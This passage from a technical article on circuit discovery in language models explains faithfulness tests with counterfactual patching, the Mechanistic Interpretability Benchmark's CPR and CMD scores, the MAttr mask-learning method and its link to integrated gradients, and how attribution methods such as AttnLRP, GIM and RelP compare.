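| b | 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| a and b | 4, 3, 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
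| a and c | 4, 0, 0 | 4 | 0 |
| b and c | 2, 3, 0 | −1 | 1.67 |
| all | 4, 3, 0 | 1 | 1 |

The LRP-0 scores of 4, −3 and 0 rank neuron a first by size, but keeping only a moves the output the wrong way. This is because LRP-0 measures from zero instead of from the counterfactual used in this test. The conductance scores of 2, −3 and −2 for the baseline (1, 0) match the effects in the table exactly. The test therefore favours methods that use the same counterfactual.

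A faithfulness of 1 also doesn't prove that a circuit works as the full network does. A circuit containing only neuron b scores 1 only because it omits both a, which raises the output by 2, and c, which lowers it by 2, and these effects cancel.

### What interventions can miss

Even patching every component in a separate run gives an incomplete account, because components can interact. A full account would need a run for every combination of components, or 2^n runs for n components. Three neurons need the eight rows above, but GPT-2 Small has 157 components even when each attention head and each MLP block counts as one, so it would need about 10^47 runs.

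Replacing components one at a time also makes redundant ones look unimportant, as in the earlier example of min(1, a + b). The reverse test restores one component in a run where everything else comes from the counterfactual, and it fails when an answer needs two neurons together.

Counterfactual values can also form combinations that no input produces. In the row that keeps a and b, the activations are a = 4, b = 3 and c = 1. Each value occurs on one of the two inputs, but a = 4 and b = 3 together require the input (1, 2), where c is off.

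The choice of counterfactual also determines what the test measures. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, the model should complete a sentence with one of two names. If the counterfactual swaps in a random name, the test measures how the model prefers the right name to a random one, which is a different task from producing the right name.

### A shared benchmark

Researchers used to test each new method with their own tasks and measures. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of Mueller and colleagues standardised the prompts, counterfactuals and scoring. Its four tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. A fifth model, trained to contain a known circuit, lets researchers check directly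 whether a method finds the right connections.

A method scores every component or connection, and the benchmark builds circuits from the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to 100%. It measures faithfulness at ten sizes and draws a curve. Two scores come from this curve:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and it rewards finding components that support the behaviour.
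- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1. Lower is better, and it rewards matching the full model, including the components that work against the behaviour.

Adding the example's neurons in the order b, c, a gives a CPR of 1.06 and a CMD of 0.39. Adding them in order of the size of their LRP-0 scores (a, b, c) gives a CPR of 0.06 and a CMD of 0.94.

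One flaw of CPR is that even a random order of components scores about 0.25. Random circuits recover almost nothing until they contain half of the components, but at 100% the circuit is the whole model, so faithfulness must be 1. The area under the line between those two points is ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. Also, because the horizontal axis is linear, circuits with up to 1% of the components, which a person might hope to understand, cover only about 1% of it.

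In the first round, the best method on average was attribution patching combined with integrated gradients. Exact patching of one connection at a time was not reliably better than these approximations. On indirect object identification, exact patching had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 Small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, where integrated gradients scored 0.02. In the model with the known circuit, exact patching ranked the true connections worse than random scores did. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they ran exact patching on fewer examples, since it was slow, and because the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many. Methods also did better when they used counterfactual values to find the circuits, as expected, because the benchmark tests circuits with those values.

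A second part of the benchmark tests how well methods find the activations that represent a given concept, such as the position of the correct answer. Sparse autoencoder features were no better on this task than the individual dimensions of the hidden state. Researchers later competed on the benchmark, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well for finding circuits.

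### Learning a mask

Mask learning searches for a circuit directly. Each component gets a mask value between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps its own activation, 0 replaces it, and values in between mix the two. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks to reduce

loss = (damage to the behaviour) + λ · (amount of the model kept)

Because many masks change together, the method can account for interactions that single interventions miss. But the constant λ has to be tuned, training can be unstable, and each run gives a circuit of only one size.

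Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, remove the second term and train for all sizes at once. (Arora was also the first author of the study of neuron circuits in Llama.) Their method, MAttr, is named after Russian nesting dolls, because each smaller circuit sits inside the next larger one. It starts with a score of zero for every component and repeats these steps:

1. Choose a random budget k, the number of components to keep, and a pair of original and counterfactual inputs.
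2. Turn the scores into mask values α_i = σ(s_i + c_k), where σ is the sigmoid function and the constant c_k makes the mask values add up to k.
3. Run the model with each activation mixed in the proportion α_i from its own value and 1 − α_i from the counterfactual value.
4. Compute a loss that is low when the model still prefers the original answer.
5. Backpropagate the loss to the scores and update them.

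After training, the scores give one ranking, from which a circuit of any size can be read off.

In the example network, a budget of 1 is divided among the three hidden neurons. The original output of 1 is lower than the counterfactual output of 4, so the output can serve as the loss. All the mask values start at 1/3, which gives activations of 2.67, 1 and 0.67 and an output of 3. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 changes the scores to −0.67 for a, 0.44 for b and 0.22 for c. With the same budget, these scores give mask values of about 0.20, 0.43 and 0.37, so the neurons are already ranked b, c, a.

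### How the first step relates to older methods

These updates follow from the chain rule. Raising a component's mask value moves its activation away from the counterfactual value and towards its own. The loss then changes at the rate

g_i = (own activation − counterfactual activation) × ∂ℓ/∂(activation)

This is input times gradient with the counterfactual as the baseline, computed in the partly replaced run. Its values for a, b and c are 2, −3 and −2.

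Raising a score increases that component's mask value, but c_k has to fall to keep the total at k, which lowers the mask values of all the components slightly. The gradient for a score is therefore

∂ℓ/∂s_i = α_i(1 − α_i) · (g_i − ḡ)

where ḡ is the average of all the g's, weighted by α(1 − α). In the example ḡ is −1 and α(1 − α) is 2/9, so the gradients are 0.67, −0.44 and −0.22. Gradient descent subtracts them, which gives the scores above.

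Before training, every mask value equals t = k/n, the share of the n components that the budget keeps. With many components, random budgets spread t evenly between 0 and 1. The expected first gradient is then approximately

∫₀¹ t(1 − t) · (g_i(t) − ḡ(t)) dt

Integrated gradients also averages g_i along the path from the counterfactual to the original input, but weights every point equally. Here the factor t(1 − t) gives the most weight to half-replaced runs and almost none to the ends. One expected training step therefore gives integrated gradients with this weighting, minus the average over all components. The path is straight in the mask values but not in the activations, because a component's own activation changes as MAttr partly replaces the components below it.

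This result holds for plain gradient descent. Adam divides the gradient by its size plus a small constant ε. When ε is tiny, the first step keeps only the gradient's sign, so that step reflects how often a component beats the average along the path, but not by how much. Arora and colleagues used a tiny ε for their main results on heads and MLP blocks, so the link to integrated gradients does not strictly apply to those results.

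### How the methods ranked

Arora and colleagues report that MAttr ranked first on the benchmark's official leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 for circuits made of connections, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The leaderboard uses a hidden test set. For the wider comparisons below, Arora and colleagues tuned and ran the other methods themselves.

One of these was GIM, from *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), which addresses a form of redundancy in attention. Suppose two tokens each have a value of 4 and 49% of the attention, while a third has a value of 0 and 2% of the attention. Lowering the first token's score moves most of its weight to the second, so the output hardly changes and its derivative with respect to that score is only about 0.04. GIM recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2 before taking gradients, which spreads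 attention more evenly and raises the derivative to about 0.08. It also holds the normalisation statistics fixed and divides the gradient at each product by the number of factors. The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

The next table gives averages over 12 combinations of task and model, on validation data, with whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the components. Arora and colleagues introduced compactness to reward small circuits. It measures how often the circuit ranks the original answer above the counterfactual one, and it uses a logarithmic axis for circuit size, so sizes from 0.1% to 1% make up a third of the score. A random ordering of the components scores about 0.05.

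| Method | CPR | Compactness | Backward passes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.46 | 0.15 | 100 to 1,000 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.29 | 500 to 5,000 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| GIM | 1.31 | 0.42 | 100 to 1,000 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Node Pruning (mask learning) | 1.35 | 0.36 | 3,000 |
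| DBM (mask learning) | 1.48 | 0.31 | 3,000 |
| MAttr | 2.06 | 0.48 | 500 |

AttnLRP, GIM and integrated gradients with enough steps score almost the same on CPR, but AttnLRP and GIM need far fewer passes. RelP did surprisingly badly. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, it scored 0.25, no better than a random order, although Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had found that it predicted the effects of patching well on the same task. Letting gradients through the attention weights, which RelP holds fixed, raised that score to 1.41. But the same change lowered the score in Llama from 1.11 to 0.41, so fixed attention does not fully explain RelP's poor results.

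Intervening on one component at a time took 63,000 to 144,000 forward passes per task. Replacing components this way gave an average CPR of about 1.15. Restoring them gave 0.28, hardly better than chance, probably because most of these behaviours need several components together.

The methods disagreed mainly about MLP blocks. MAttr and the weak gradient methods ranked attention heads similarly but MLP blocks very differently. The rankings from AttnLRP, mask learning and single interventions were closer to MAttr's. In the RelP experiments, plain attribution patching had also failed most clearly on MLP outputs. So an unreliable method may look sound to someone who checks only how it ranks attention heads.

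Arora and colleagues also trained the older mask methods at many sizes and combined the results. This brought both methods to within 0.21 of MAttr's CPR on the test data, but took about 50 times as much compute. Even though the circuits were trained separately, on average 97% of the components in a smaller DBM circuit also appeared in the larger ones, so forcing circuits to nest probably does little harm.

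### When a circuit outdoes the model

The results for individual MLP neurons show more clearly what scores well on each of the two measures. They are averaged over eight tasks in Llama-3.1 8B, four on subject–verb agreement and four on arithmetic.

| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Input times gradient | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.47 | 0.60 |
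| AttnLRP | 1.63 | 0.54 |
| DBM | 4.76 | 0.25 |
| MAttr | 6.22 | 0.56 |
| MAttr, trained mostly on small budgets | 3.90 | 0.62 |

MAttr has more than four times the CPR of integrated gradients, but lower compactness unless training concentrates on small circuits. The compactness gap is wider for circuits made of connections, the kind used for the leaderboard result. On validation data, MAttr's compactness was 0.83, compared with 0.94 for expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that samples one point on the path per example. MAttr also used more backward passes, 5,000 compared with at most 1,000 for expected gradients.

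A CPR of 6 means that the circuits favour the original answer far more strongly than the full model does, because they leave out components that oppose that answer. In the example, the circuit of b and c overshoots to a faithfulness of 1.67 for the same reason. Such a circuit shows which components can push towards an answer, but it doesn't reproduce the balance of support and opposition that produced the model's output.

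Much of MAttr's lead on CPR comes from training on nearly the same quantity that CPR measures. Arora and colleagues tried other losses on ten tasks, with attention heads and MLP blocks as the components. The usual loss, which rewards the largest possible preference for the original answer, gave an average CPR of 1.67. Two losses that reward matching the full model gave 0.96 and 0.98, below several of the gradient methods. Compactness was 0.52 with all three losses.

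Computing the scores only from gradients at the starting point, with no training, has a similar effect. On the 12 benchmark combinations, CPR fell from 2.06 to 1.33, which is close to the 1.31 of expected gradients, as the derivation predicts. Compactness fell only from 0.48 to 0.47. Training therefore helps a lot with strengthening a behaviour, but little with finding a small set of components that preserves it.

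A separate check used MLP neurons in layer 18 that earlier researchers had linked to arithmetic through interventions. With plain gradient descent or Adam with a large ε, MAttr ranked these neurons at least as highly as integrated gradients did. MAttr with a tiny ε and the other mask methods found them no better than chance, even though their CPR was high. This is good evidence for MAttr with the right settings, but it also suggests that CPR alone is not enough to choose a method for neurons.

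The ranking of methods also depends on the value that replaces each activation. When Arora and colleagues used zero instead of counterfactual values, the strong gradient methods lost much of their advantage, and AttnLRP did much better than the expected gradients method. MAttr did well in both settings, but it had been trained separately for each.

### Whether the impossibility theorem applies

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that complete and linear attributions can do no better than chance at showing how the output responds to a change near the current input. Arora and colleagues give two reasons why this impossibility theorem does not apply to MAttr.

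The formal reason is that MAttr is neither complete nor linear. Adding 10 to every score changes c_k by −10 and leaves the masks unchanged, so the sum of the scores has no meaning. With only one component, the budget fixes its mask value and its score stays at zero, so linearity would force all scores to be zero. Both points are correct but prove little, because subtracting the average from a set of integrated gradients also makes them incomplete, yet leaves their ranking just as uninformative about local changes.

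The other reason is more substantial. Bilodeau and colleagues had recommended methods that optimise directly for the user's task, and MAttr does so. But this helps only if the loss and the interventions match what the user wants to know. Consider a network with two components, p and q, and the output

o = ReLU(p − 1) + q − 2·ReLU(q − 1.5)

Components p and q are both 2 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual, and replacing either one lowers the output by 1. If MAttr is trained to keep the output high with a fixed budget of 1, training moves the mask values to 0.25 for p and 0.75 for q. The mixed activations are then 0.5 and 1.5, and the output is 1.5, higher than when one component is kept whole and the other is replaced. So q ranks first, even though a small increase in q on the original input lowers the output, while a small increase in p raises it.

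The ranking does not show this, because training only moved the activations between 0 and 2 and never measured the slope at 2. It even ranks q higher because of a mixed activation that neither input produces. Measuring the local effect would require training on small changes around the original activations, or simply computing the derivative.

Because the loss can be chosen freely, MAttr can score weights as well as activations. Arora and colleagues found that a small share of the weight changes from fine-tuning can account for a trained behaviour.
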